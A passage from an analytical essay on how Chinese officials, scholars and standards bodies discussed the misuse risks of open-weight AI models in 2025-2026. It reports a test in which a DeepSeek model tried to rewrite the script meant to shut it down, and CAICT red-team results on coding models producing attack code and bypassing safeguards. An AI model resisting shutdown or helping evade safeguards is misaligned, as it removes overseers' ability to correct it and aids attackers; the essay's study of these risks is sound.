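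The essay does not mention misuse. It treats risk only as a subject on which countries write standards, such as "AI Risk Management", and Liu worries that Americans have too much say in them. If standards spread abroad with the code, as his plan assumes, companies could spread safety tests the same way, but he does not suggest this. His plan also leaves no obvious room for delaying a release, since early adopters can't try a company's best model if the company holds it back.

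The comparison with TCP/IP is weaker than Liu suggests. Computers have to follow the same rules to exchange data, so every new TCP/IP user gave others more reason to adopt it, and anyone who refused could not connect with them. People who use different language models can still work together, and a developer can often replace one model with another easily. A country could therefore win many users for its open models but gain little lasting influence over standards. Liu also had a personal interest in part of the plan, because he recommended embedding standards in AIRSHIP, an open-source robotics project in which he was involved.

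### Openness as a way to win the Global South

Di Dongsheng, an international relations scholar at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks with government officials, went further in *China's AI Strategy*, an essay published in his university's *Overseas Monthly Report* in September 2025. He claims that American companies are chasing a godlike superintelligence and keeping their models closed, while Chinese companies "uniformly" choose open source and focus on practical uses. That was an exaggeration, as Baidu had adopted open source less than three months earlier and some companies closed their best models again in 2026.

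Di wrote that giving models away lets China prevent American companies from forming a monopoly and draw other countries and developers to its side. He compared this to Mao Zedong's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", which meant building strength in the periphery before attacking the centre. More than six billion people live outside China and the United States, and Di expected victory to go to the country whose AI could learn from their data and earn money from them. He therefore wanted China to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many other countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, even at a loss. He also wanted companies to keep offering open and free models as part of this campaign.

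Di's argument for openness better explains how to weaken American companies than how to strengthen Chinese ones. Foreigners who download R1 may stop paying OpenAI, but that alone gives China nothing to learn from, because when people run an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer receives neither their data nor their money. Di's plan works only if these users also buy Chinese cloud services, robots or cars, and a cheap closed service might serve that purpose as well as an open model.

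Di did not mention misuse either, although he listed military systems among the technologies China should encourage other countries to adopt. In the same essay, he predicted that AI would destroy jobs without creating many new ones, that humanity would split into those who control AI and those it controls, and that there would be more conflict than harmony. He also expected governments to give the most money to the groups that frightened them most. Since he could publish such bleak predictions, he is unlikely to have left out cyberattacks because he had to sound optimistic.

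Di's doubts about the technology better explain his silence on the risks of open weights. He suspected that superintelligence would never arrive and that the American AI boom was a bubble. Someone who expects AI to remain a skilled craftsman, as he put it, has less reason to fear how others will use the weights. Liu was writing about exports. Neither man is known for work on AI safety, and neither essay has an earlier version to compare it with, so their silence is weak evidence that anyone stopped warning about the risks after R1.

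These essays could still make caution harder to defend. If China loses whenever a country adopts an American model, then anyone who proposes testing a Chinese model for three more months has to explain why the delay is worth the risk of losing more countries. By the same reasoning, a company that withholds a model hurts China as well as its own business. But Liu and Di did not criticise anyone in China for wanting limits. Their way of thinking was not especially Chinese either, since Liu had taken his premise from the president of Microsoft.

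### Risks in a Chinese Academy of Sciences journal

Academics who compared open and closed models directly said more about the dangers. In March 2025, at the height of the enthusiasm for DeepSeek, Zheng Xiaolong and Li Jiatong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its university published *Discussion on open-source and closed-source technology models in era of artificial intelligence* in the academy's policy journal. They warned that malicious users could extract sensitive information from open models or use them to produce false information, which could harm public safety. They added that attackers can examine open code for weaknesses, and that making models robust under these conditions was an urgent problem.

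The two researchers worry that outsiders can see the code and weights, but they also write that this visibility lets the community find and repair faults quickly. They cite a Linux Foundation report on how much faster this happens in open systems. Their article therefore includes both Fu Ying's argument and Bengio's, though they do not say which should count for more.

They recommend mild regulation that would stop serious risks while leaving plenty of room for innovation, and they warn against rules so strict that they destroy the industry. Much of their discussion of solutions is about copyright and fairer performance tests. One proposal is a "data passport" that would record who owns the training data and share the income with the owners. They do not propose testing models for dangerous abilities before release.

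But they defended the right to keep a model closed. They wrote that the "hot" development of large models needed some "cold" thinking, that there was no single answer to whether an organisation should move a step faster or half a beat slower, and that governments should respect each institution's choice. The article, which one of the country's most important scientific institutions published in Chinese about seven weeks after R1, gave no support to the idea that patriotism now required open release.

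### The Shanghai report on responsible open source

A longer study, *Open-Source AI* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), followed in July, written for a project based at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. It had official backing, with Shanghai's industry commission and internet regulator listed as guiding bodies. It also had ties to Alibaba. Two of the eight drafters worked for the company's research institute, and the team ran a survey with ModelScope, Alibaba's platform for sharing open models. ModelScope had grown from about 4,000 models in mid-2024, according to Caixin's summary, to more than 70,000 a year later.

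Jia and colleagues argue that the race to spend the most on data and computing had made AI the business of a few secretive companies. They take DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a sign that there was another way forward, and propose cooperation as the central value of open source. Part of their case comes from game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, each player chooses what is best for itself given what the others are doing, whereas in a "Kantian equilibrium" each player asks what it would want everyone to do. A company that thinks in the second way may publish its model because it would not want every company to keep its models secret. This is a sensible way to describe cooperation between developers, but it gives no protection against someone who takes the weights and has no interest in cooperating.

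The survey ran from 14 to 19 July and drew 1,136 valid responses, mostly from users of ModelScope's site and developer groups, who were likely to support open source. 70% said they had joined because they believed AI should be open. Jia and colleagues also asked about six possible benefits of openness. Safety drew the least agreement, with 61% saying openness helped make AI safer at least sometimes, compared with over 70% for each of the other five benefits.

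| Reason | For choosing open AI | For choosing closed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | 56% | 29% |
| Easier to deploy | 48% | 27% |
| Better control of safety risks | 32% | 43% |
| Better performance | 12% | 27% |

Survey respondents' most common reason for choosing a closed model was to control safety risks. Unknown safety risks were also the most common answer, at 37%, to a question about what most discouraged companies from adopting open-source AI. But 36% of respondents complained that AI was not open enough. Half a year after R1's release, many people in the open-source community itself were willing to name safety as a weakness of open models, and the survey team published the results under the guidance of two government offices.

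The 37% cannot be counted as cautionary voices, because the survey asked about *anquan* without separating dangers to the user from dangers to other people. A company that prefers a closed model because of *anquan* may be worried about leaked data or a hidden flaw in the code rather than misuse. Bengio had been talking about dangers to other people, which a business has little reason to consider when it chooses a supplier.

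The paper's recommendations are clearer. It says that recognising the importance of open source does not mean letting it grow in a disorderly way, and that how well anyone can control its risks remains very uncertain. It asks everyone involved to take those risks seriously and to make safety part of the open-source spirit. It singles out the release of the most advanced models as a new challenge and calls for closing the gap in "safety capability", which probably means that some developers and users are much less able to protect themselves than others. It lists ethical guidelines, platform rules, checks on whether a model's content complies with the law, and safety tests by outside organisations as existing safeguards.

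Jia and colleagues do not consider withholding any model. They name no ability that should stop a release, set no threshold and do not ask for a law that would make the tests compulsory. One of their slogans is to "govern in use", which suits problems that appear gradually and that a developer can correct. It suits a model that helps someone build a weapon much less well, because the weights have been public for months by the time anyone notices. They mention neither weapons nor cyberattacks, so they do not explain how their approach would deal with them.

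### Manageable, but on what evidence?

Some Chinese writing about open source in 2025 still discussed risk. Li, Liu and Di left it out when they wrote or spoke about markets and foreign influence. Fu, Zheng Xiaolong and Li Jiatong, and Jia's team acknowledged it but treated it as something developers, platforms and governments could manage while open releases continued. They may well have been right about R1, but none of them gave much empirical evidence, such as tests of how far an open model helps an attacker or how long its protections survive further training.

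Jia's team had written about safety before R1, publishing *AI Safety as a Global Public Good* at WAIC in July 2024. A year later it also applied the phrase "global public good" to Chinese open models, as commentators on the *People's Daily* website had done in February. The team still asked readers to treat safety as a public good, but this was now one of five recommendations and came after calls to promote the open-source spirit and reform open-source governance. The emphasis had changed, although a report on the value of open source would naturally give safety less space than a report on safety.

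The best comparison is Xue Lan, an adviser to the Shanghai report. The report treated the danger of open models as more serious than he had on the 2024 panel, so he had probably not become less cautious, though advisers don't necessarily agree with everything in a report. But it did not repeat the call for mandatory safety evaluations from the scientists' dialogue he attended in Shanghai the same month. As in 2024, the strict proposals for advanced AI remained separate from the discussion of open source, even when the same person took part in both.

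## What official and technical bodies warned of after the release

Chinese leaders and their technical advisers kept warning about AI after R1 came out. In the first months, none of the main warnings mentioned model weights. But in September 2025, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, named open-source models as a source of risk, which it had not done before R1's release.

### Official safety talk in early 2025

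Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, China's top official for science and technology, spoke at Davos on 21 January 2025, the day after R1's release. He called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", a danger that is very likely but neglected. He also compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can accelerate with confidence. Concordia AI points out that top officials rarely use the rhino label for a specific risk, and that in finance the label has tended to accompany government action. Ding had probably prepared the speech before anyone knew how the world would react to R1, so it mainly shows what the leadership thought before the model was celebrated.

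Official statements from the following month are more informative because they came at the height of the celebration. On 25 February the government published a new national emergency plan that lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later, at a Politburo study session on public safety, Xi Jinping called AI safety a critical part of national security. The leaders grouped it with disaster prevention and food and drug safety, and wanted to deal with such dangers before they caused harm. Xi had met DeepSeek's founder in Beijing 11 days before the session.

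Leading research institutions announced the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris summit that February. Its founding members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Xue Lan, who had defended open source on the 2024 panel, introduced it as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its founding pivotal for China's governance of the most advanced AI but see substantial challenges for it at home. The association claimed official support, and state media covered it extensively, but at first no government representative publicly endorsed it. At WAIC that July, it held an event on AI's technical progress and applications.

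Leaders did not always stress AI safety. At the legislature's annual meeting in March, the government's main work report said more about large models than the previous year's but nothing about AI safety. The state planning agency's report, however, mentioned safety in AI research for the first time.

As far as Concordia AI's detailed accounts show, none of these statements addressed the release of weights, so they do not count as warnings about it. They may have indirectly helped people who wanted to give such warnings, because a scholar writing about the risks of open weights in March 2025 could have quoted the Politburo on preventing dangers in advance.

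### TC260's framework before R1

TC260, which works under the internet regulator, published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, four months before R1, and a second version a year later. Neither version is binding, but TC260 uses the framework to plan technical standards. In January 2025 it circulated a draft list of 24 current and future standards. A change in the framework can therefore affect what companies have to do a year or two later.

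TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill people need to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also listed automated cyberattacks and the possibility that AI might one day copy itself and try to seize control from humans.

The drafters did not connect any of these dangers with open weights. They mentioned open source only in a passage on supply chains, where they recommended sharing AI technology "under open-source terms" and developing chips and software jointly. Elsewhere they complained that certain countries used export restrictions to disrupt the supply of technology, so openness was part of their answer to a security problem. The closest they came to naming a risk of open models was "model reuse", where a flaw in a foundation model passes to every product that other companies build on it. This can also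 happen with closed models.

TC260 asked developers to test their models regularly, set clear rules for the tests and write detailed reports. It wanted the government to register AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning ability. It also recommended tracing who uses AI systems and for what, to keep the systems out of weapons programmes. It advised service providers to reserve the right to cut off customers who misuse the systems.

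An open-weight developer can run the tests but cannot trace or cut off people who have downloaded the model. TC260 also asked developers to leave sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of the training material, a measure that suits open models better because removing a model's protections cannot expose knowledge it never learned. A well-informed attacker could still train the model on new data.

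### What TC260 added in version 2.0

TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe it as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. They attribute the new attention to the rapid spread of such models by Chinese developers.

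| Subject | Version 1.0 (September 2024) | Version 2.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of openness | Makes the supply of technology more secure | Small, efficient open models make AI easier to deploy |
| Flaws that spread between models | A risk of reusing any foundation model | A risk that also comes from open-source models |
| Criminal use | A risk of AI in general | Open models make it easier to train "malicious models" |
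| Measure aimed at open models | None | Better assessment of how flaws spread |
| Advice to developers | Regular tests and reports | Detailed measures for each stage, from research to use |

The warning about flaws extends what TC260 had already written about model reuse, but the warning about criminals is new. Yoshua Bengio had made much the same argument to Fu Ying in Paris seven months earlier, and TC260, a committee under China's internet regulator, had now adopted it. TC260 was not a cautionary voice by this comparison's definition before R1, but it became one when it tied a risk to open release and asked for more assessment.

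TC260 was mildly cautious, proposing only to strengthen "the assessment of security flaws propagation", which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Such an assessment might help a hospital discover that the open model it uses has inherited a weakness, but it would not stop someone from downloading a sound model and training it to write malicious code. TC260 did not ask developers to test for that danger before publishing weights, or say which capabilities should rule out a release.

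The new risk levels also do not depend on whether anyone can download a model's weights. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Ten days after publishing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the levels into a formal standard.

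Some of the other additions in version 2.0 changed less than they seem to. The advice to keep weapons data out of training, which Sheehan and Singer mention as one of its countermeasures, repeats advice TC260 gave in 2024. Version 2.0 also suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, to guard against a loss of control. A company can install these on its own servers, but they are of little use against a copy that somebody else runs.

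Alibaba and Huawei were among the many contributors to version 2.0. Alibaba depends heavily on open models, which may help explain why TC260 asked for so little. But its participation also shows that a company with a commercial interest in openness could contribute to a document that warned about it.

The warning also reached readers outside the standards committee. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, explained the framework to Chinese readers and considered its treatment of extreme risks, such as AI-designed weapons of mass destruction, one of the most important changes. That November, the state newspaper China Daily (2025) reported on the framework in English and highlighted the drafters' remark in the preface that open, efficient small models had strongly lowered the barrier to deploying AI. The drafters described these models as a breakthrough that had exceeded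 expectations, so they were impressed by open models as well as worried about them.

That September, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* said that Chinese academics and commentators were still debating AI governance intensely, but that the government had grown cautious about issuing new binding rules and seemed little influenced by academic arguments. If that is right, experts after R1 were still free to argue but were losing influence. However, this is one commentator's impression, and it concerns AI in general.

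### Rules for people who download

TC260 published a third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, on 14 September 2026. Its preface says that AI has made cyberattacks so much more automated and capable that it is changing the balance between attackers and defenders. The framework also urges people to watch for AI systems that improve themselves faster than humans can predict or control. Much of the new material is about AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

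Version 3.0 also gave open models more attention, according to an interview in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), published on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网. The interviewer said it strengthens the security of the open-source ecosystem and spells out what people who download and use open models are forbidden to do. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, replied that safety measures should become stricter as the risk rises. Wen did not think this would hold back innovation.

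Rules about downloading put the duty on the user, whereas Bengio objected to the decision to publish. These rules can guide companies that want to behave well and give regulators a standard for judging those that don't, but criminals will ignore them, particularly those outside China. Even so, in two years TC260 had gone from recommending openness, to warning about it, to setting limits on how people use open models.

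The official announcement, which Xinhua reprinted as *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), describes how TC260 updated its list of risks and countermeasures but does not mention open source.

### CAICT's tests of open coding models

The most detailed Chinese measurements of misuse risk came from CAICT, which published a 58-page safety report on 24 November 2025. It included tests of 15 open-source coding models. Nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

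*AI Safety in China* gives results for three kinds of task. When testers without expert knowledge described what they wanted in ordinary language, they obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. In 9.5% of cases, the code could have done real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used more advanced tricks to bypass their protections. When testers gave the models existing code and asked for a malicious version, the models resisted 53.7% of the time. The models also made mistakes when explaining code, but CAICT thought this ability was harder to misuse.

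Most Chinese writing on open source in 2025 lacked evidence of this kind. The numbers do not show whether open models add to the risk already posed by closed ones, because CAICT did not run the same tests on closed models. A criminal might have got similar code from ChatGPT. The tests may also understate the danger of open models, because someone with the weights can train away a model's protections instead of trying to get around them with cleverly worded requests, as the testers did.

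A model that can write working code may still fail to carry out an attack. Around the same time, researchers at the Shanghai AI Lab and two other Chinese institutions tested seven leading models on PACEbench, a set of simulated break-ins. The models could exploit some single weaknesses but did much worse on networks of several machines, and none got past real defences such as a web firewall. The researchers concluded that models at the time did not pose a significant threat in real attacks. TC260's description of cyberattacks in September 2026 shows that this conclusion was soon out of date.

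CAICT named the three companies but not the models that did badly. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of CAICT's results are anonymous. A company choosing a coding model could not tell from the report which two to avoid, and no developer had to defend itself in public. The anonymity weakens the warning, but it is poor evidence of narrowing, since CAICT has a history of publishing anonymous results.

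CAICT did criticise R1 by name for other faults. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it found that 6% of R1's chains of reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which it called a new type of content risk. It also reported that researchers at Peking University had found that a short phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree could make R1 reason without stopping. CAICT said that harmful answers from another Chinese reasoning model from 2025, which it did not name, rose by 200% under attack.

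A state think tank was thus free to publicly report faults in the country's most celebrated model. But the faults it reported were unwelcome text and wasted computing, and readers could learn about them without asking whether DeepSeek should have released the weights.

### How CAICT ranked loss of control

In the same report, CAICT proposed ranking risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave top priority to severe dangers that already occur in current systems, and medium priority to chatbot data leaks because they are common but do less damage. It gave medium-to-low priority to self-awareness and loss of control in future general AI, which it considered extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. It still called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation for these risks.

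This ranking would disappoint Zeng Yi or Gao Wen, who had warned about superintelligence and human extinction before R1. But CAICT kept the subject on its list and explained the ranking, which looks more like a judgement that the risk is unlikely than an attempt to avoid a forbidden topic. The omission of biological, chemical and nuclear misuse is harder to explain, because CAICT's own president had stressed those risks in public and TC260 had covered them only two months before.

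Among the technical documents, CAICT's regular tests are the strongest evidence that the range of risks being considered narrowed. Its first benchmark, in April 2024, covered risks such as power-seeking and hostility to humanity, but the results it published in 2025 covered only false statements and the security of coding models. ChinAI first concluded that the tests were covering less, but withdrew that conclusion after finding the coding tests. *AI Safety in China* still describes the 2025 results as narrower than the original plan.

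If political pressure caused that change, its effect did not last. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark, though the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these additions. Pressure to protect open models would also be an odd explanation, because the coding tests that CAICT kept covered only open models.

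### Why open source is hard to police

In a separate report on AI governance, published in January 2026, CAICT wrote that open release has made AI markedly easier to obtain and use, which also makes abuse and attacks easier. It added that simple safeguards on the provider's own systems are hard to apply to open models because harm can arise anywhere in a long chain of developers and users.

Zheng Xiaolong and Li Jiatong had expected the community to repair faults quickly, but CAICT explained why the usual repairs may not reach everyone. This is close to the central argument against open weights.

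CAICT's report next describes a different danger. Ollama, a program for running models such as DeepSeek's on users' own computers, left a network port open by default without requiring a password, so outsiders could steal information, feed the system false data or shut it down. This harms the person who downloaded the model, and better settings would fix it. Criminal misuse is also a matter of *anquan*, but unlike this problem, it gives a reason to withhold weights.

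A slide version of the report contains a more alarming example, which ChinAI translated. According to the slide, KawaiiGPT, a chatbot for criminals, and other black-market tools spread on the code-sharing site GitHub in September 2025, and people could set them up on a Linux computer in under five minutes. ChinAI cites another analysis that found such tools technically underwhelming, although they do help low-level hackers. The slide also does not establish that published weights made KawaiiGPT possible, since a program on GitHub can send its requests to a model that somebody else hosts. The example shows how easily criminal tools spread, but it is weak evidence about the risks of open models in particular. The full report leaves KawaiiGPT out.

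CAICT's recommendations do not match its diagnosis. It advised developers to choose training data carefully, attack their own models to find weaknesses and decide in advance how much risk they would accept. For the last of these, it cited as an example OpenAI's rule of deploying only models rated medium risk or below. A rule like that would sometimes stop a release if it were applied to open weights. But CAICT did not apply it to them, and none of its recommendations concerns whether or when a company should publish a model.

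The report also records that the number of companies signed up to the safety commitments DeepSeek endorsed before R1 had by then grown from 17 to 22, and that 18 had published details of what they were doing to meet them.

### Concordia AI's monitoring

Outside the ministries, Concordia AI launched a platform in 2025 to monitor the risks of the most advanced models. *People's Daily* and a newspaper belonging to the state news agency Xinhua covered the launch. Party papers that had praised DeepSeek's openness as a gift to the world were therefore willing to publicise an organisation that looks for dangers in such models. It is unclear from the newsletter whether their articles mentioned open weights.

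In late November 2026, Concordia AI published a test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It did so in 12% of cases with the provider's filters active and in 40% without them. Anyone who runs the model from its weights can leave those filters out, so the gap gives an idea of how much protection can depend on the company that hosts a model. However, the test concerned loss of control rather than misuse, and a model's behavior in a staged shutdown may be a poor guide to its behavior in normal use.

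DeepSeek published its own risk policy about a week later, which referred to a list of red lines that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab had drawn up. The policy was part of a dispute about limits that had by then become much more direct.

### The same experts, and some new ones

Two of the four Chinese scientists who had asked in 2023 for advanced models, including open-source copies, to be registered were still warning about AI after R1. Zeng Yi helped lead an expert report for the World Internet Conference in November 2025. The internet regulator organises this conference, China's most prominent on the subject. Zeng and around 40 colleagues described threats to "even human survival" and wanted countries to be able to suspend dangerous experiments and halt model deployment in an emergency. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

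Ya-Qin Zhang said in a lecture in December 2025 that the threat of people using AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had risen from low to medium. This was more specific than his recorded remarks at WAIC in 2024. In the published summaries, neither man repeats the clause about open-source copies, which their joint statement had already dropped before R1.

Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, addressed the subject more directly in an academic essay on biosafety in late 2025. She warned that AI could make it easier to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological material, especially if someone retrained a model to remove its safety features. Open weights make such retraining easiest, although some companies also let customers retrain closed models. Xiao wanted more cooperation through the United Nations and, as far as the newsletter's summary shows, did not propose limits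 on release.

In early 2026 the discussion of open models became more practical. The legal scholars Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe proposed a permanent centre for assessing open-source risks, and Concordia AI helped organise a workshop in Paris on managing the risks of open-weight models. Concordia AI also wrote in its newsletter that interest in governing open source had been rising steadily in China. In March, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety chaired by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab, who wanted it to anticipate the risks of the most advanced systems. The six priorities TC260 announced for 2026 included agents and safety guardrails, but not open models.

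That spring, the authorities also showed that they can warn very publicly about a popular AI product. OpenClaw, an agent that performs tasks on a user's computer, had spread quickly in China. The industry ministry's vulnerability database, the computer emergency response centre and the Ministry of State Security all issued warnings about it. The security ministry called its guide a manual for raising lobsters safely, and the phrase drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on the emergency centre's warning over 100,000 times.

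No warning about open weights in 2025 reached nearly as many people as the warnings about OpenClaw. This is surely partly because OpenClaw could leak a user's own data, which worries people more than what a stranger might do with a model. Unlike DeepSeek, OpenClaw was not a symbol of national success, so the episode cannot show whether officials would have been as blunt about DeepSeek.

### Why confidence might bring more control

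Official bodies grew more cautious about open models just as China celebrated one. A theory from Singer and Sheehan would explain this. They argue that when China's leaders feel behind in technology, they loosen the rules to help companies catch up, and when they feel strong, they reassert control.

They trace this through three periods. From 2017 to early 2020, the government invested heavily in AI and regulated it very little. Chinese companies then came to dominate facial recognition and the economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, so the party felt confident enough to fine technology companies heavily and write strict rules for algorithms. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that confidence. The economy was also weak, with more than a fifth of young people out of work by mid-2023, and regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI.

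R1 restored the leaders' confidence, so the theory predicts more control from 2025 on. But the economy did not recover at the same time, and investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in early 2025 from a year earlier. Singer and Sheehan point out that confidence and growth had always moved together until then, so they hesitate to predict which would matter more.

They found some early signs of control. In March 2025, regulators adopted rules requiring labels on AI-generated content. Provincial officials reportedly told headhunters to stop recruiting DeepSeek's staff, in addition to the reported investor screening and surrendered passports at the company. The authorities also told leading AI researchers to avoid travel to the United States, in case they revealed sensitive information.

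These measures protect secrets and control content but do not restrict the release of weights. DeepSeek's employees could not travel freely because of what they knew, even though anyone abroad could download the model they had made. Officials apparently valued the knowledge of how to build the next model more than the finished one, and nothing in these measures suggests that they saw published weights as a danger.

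Singer and Sheehan developed their theory from only two earlier turning points, and it predicts control in general, not which risks will be controlled. TC260's new warnings fit the theory, but a simpler explanation fits them equally well: open models had become more capable and more common, so the standards committee had more to worry about.

The theory complicates the narrowing hypothesis because more official caution does not have to mean more freedom for critics. A government that tightens its control of AI policy could write its own warnings about open models while companies and scholars wait to see what it wants. Singer and Sheehan's conjecture about companies hesitating to depart from party norms fits this possibility.

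Whether that hesitation reduces caution depends on the norms. In early 2025 party newspapers were praising open release, so a company that publicly cited safety as its reason for withholding weights would have stood out. After September 2025 a company could cite TC260 to justify testing an open model more thoroughly, but not to justify keeping the weights private.

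## The debate over limits on open release in 2026

In 2026 the Chinese government began to consider keeping the weights of the country's strongest models from foreigners, and possibly from everyone. Almost no Chinese expert had publicly asked for this before R1. Anyone who had kept quiet about the dangers of open release in 2025 now had a good opportunity to speak up.

### From Mythos to Kimi K3

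In April the American company Anthropic announced that it had used its new model, Claude Mythos, to find flaws that had gone unnoticed for years in widely used software, including the operating system OpenBSD. Anthropic gave Mythos only to organisations it trusted, so they could repair their systems, and later released a weaker version to the public. In June the US Commerce Department placed export controls on the company's latest products because of their hacking abilities, but lifted them by early July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026).

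A developer can give defenders a head start only while it keeps a model's weights private. If a Chinese company published the weights of an equally capable model, attackers would get it on the same day as defenders. Mythos worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

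On 7 July Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) to discuss curbing overseas access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law, according to Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Jamestown Foundation, 2026).

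Nine days after that report, on 16 July, the start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, about four times as many as R1. Moonshot called it the world's largest open-weight system and said its performance was close to that of Anthropic's Fable model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Within a day, K3 became the first Chinese model to overtake Fable 5 on a popular ranking for frontend coding, which means programming the parts of a website that users see.

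That skill has little to do with hacking. Webster cites an analysis by the American and British governments that rated the top Chinese models well below the leading American ones in offensive cyber ability. But it also found that K3's safeguards did not stop the model from trying to write attack code or carry out cyber operations.

Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Officials therefore had eleven days after the launch to stop the release, at a time when the talks were recent and the whole industry was watching. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed it. Webster infers that officials did not consider K3, or other recent open models such as DeepSeek V4, an unacceptable risk, because they could have stopped the releases by legal or other means. This is the most natural explanation, though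 the release could also have gone ahead because officials disagreed about it.

### Both halves of Xi's speech

On 17 July, between K3's launch and the upload of its weights, Xi Jinping gave his first keynote at WAIC. He told the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". He also warned that AI was "advancing at a staggering speed" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems.

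Webster disagrees with some foreign observers who took Xi's line on open source as a final decision in favour of open weights. Only the first of Xi's four views on international AI development was about openness. The second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and the speech closed with a call for better measures against loss of control. Webster compares this with a formula Xi used in 2014, that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition of development. China's rules on generative AI also give development and security equal weight. Webster thinks officials know that the two can conflict and insist on having both.

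The speech was still more useful to supporters of open weights than to their critics. Xi said open source should be encouraged, whereas the published accounts of his warnings mention only AI in general. Supporters could therefore quote him directly, while a scholar who wanted to hold back a powerful model would have to explain why his warnings applied to weights.

Xi had also made a promise to other countries. Twenty-nine states had just signed up as founding members of a new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai and aimed mainly at developing countries. Cheung and Wang regard access to Chinese models as its main attraction. If Beijing later kept its best models at home, it would withdraw much of what it had offered. Anyone in China who proposes this now therefore faces a foreign policy objection as well as a commercial one.

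### Scholars who wanted to keep some weights private

Huang Li made the most explicit Chinese proposal for a ban in a 2026 article in *Science and Technology Management Research*. According to Cheung and Wang, Huang wants the government to draw up a negative list of models whose weights nobody may publish. The list would cover models whose weights people could use to work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Searches of the debate in 2023 and 2024, before R1's release, had found no prominent Chinese expert who wanted to keep weights private.

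The part about vulnerabilities would need a threshold. Most strong coding models can find some software flaws, and defenders use them to do so, so a literal reading might bar nearly all of China's best models from open release. The part about weapons is easier to defend but hard to apply. CNAS warns that governments lack reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, and if regulators wrongly clear an open model, they cannot correct the mistake.

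Huang's work was part of a major project of the National Social Science Fund, which distributes state research money. The fund may not share Huang's conclusions, but Huang probably would not have used a state grant to study a subject he thought was forbidden.

Chen Bing of Nankai University made a related proposal in a more prominent setting, a roundtable that the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court held in May. Chen suggested three tiers:

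- for basic and general-purpose technology, companies would file information with regulators and could then release it
- for strategic and frontier technology, they would have to pass a security assessment and comply with export controls
- core technology that affects national security would, in principle, stay closed, or would be open only within strict limits

Huang and Chen would restrict different models, because Huang considers what an attacker could do with the weights and Chen considers how much the technology matters to the country. Huang's criterion would restrict a small model that is unusually good at designing toxins, but Chen's might not if regulators did not think of it as frontier technology. A very large model that excels at designing computer chips could be restricted under Chen's criterion but not Huang's. Both scholars are cautionary voices as this comparison defines the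 term, but only Huang's argument, as Cheung and Wang report it, is clearly about misuse.

At the same roundtable, Gu Lingyun of Peking University worried that nobody can recall published weights or trace modified copies. Gu also called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". On sovereignty, Cheung and Wang explain that ministries, banks and the armed forces need a model's weights to run it offline on secret data, and that no foreign supplier can cut them off once they have the weights. This is a strong reason for those institutions to have the weights, but not for publishing them, because a company could supply them privately under contract. The sovereignty argument is therefore compatible with much stricter limits on open release than China has now.

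Other scholars argued in a single text for both promoting and restraining open models. In June, Zhang Huibin of Southwest University of Political Science and Law and Xu Lei wrote that countries that adopt Chinese open models will "naturally accept" the standards that come with them. Liu Shaoshan had hoped for the same thing in 2025 when he proposed "code-as-standard". Unlike Liu, Zhang Huibin also argued for tiered regulation.

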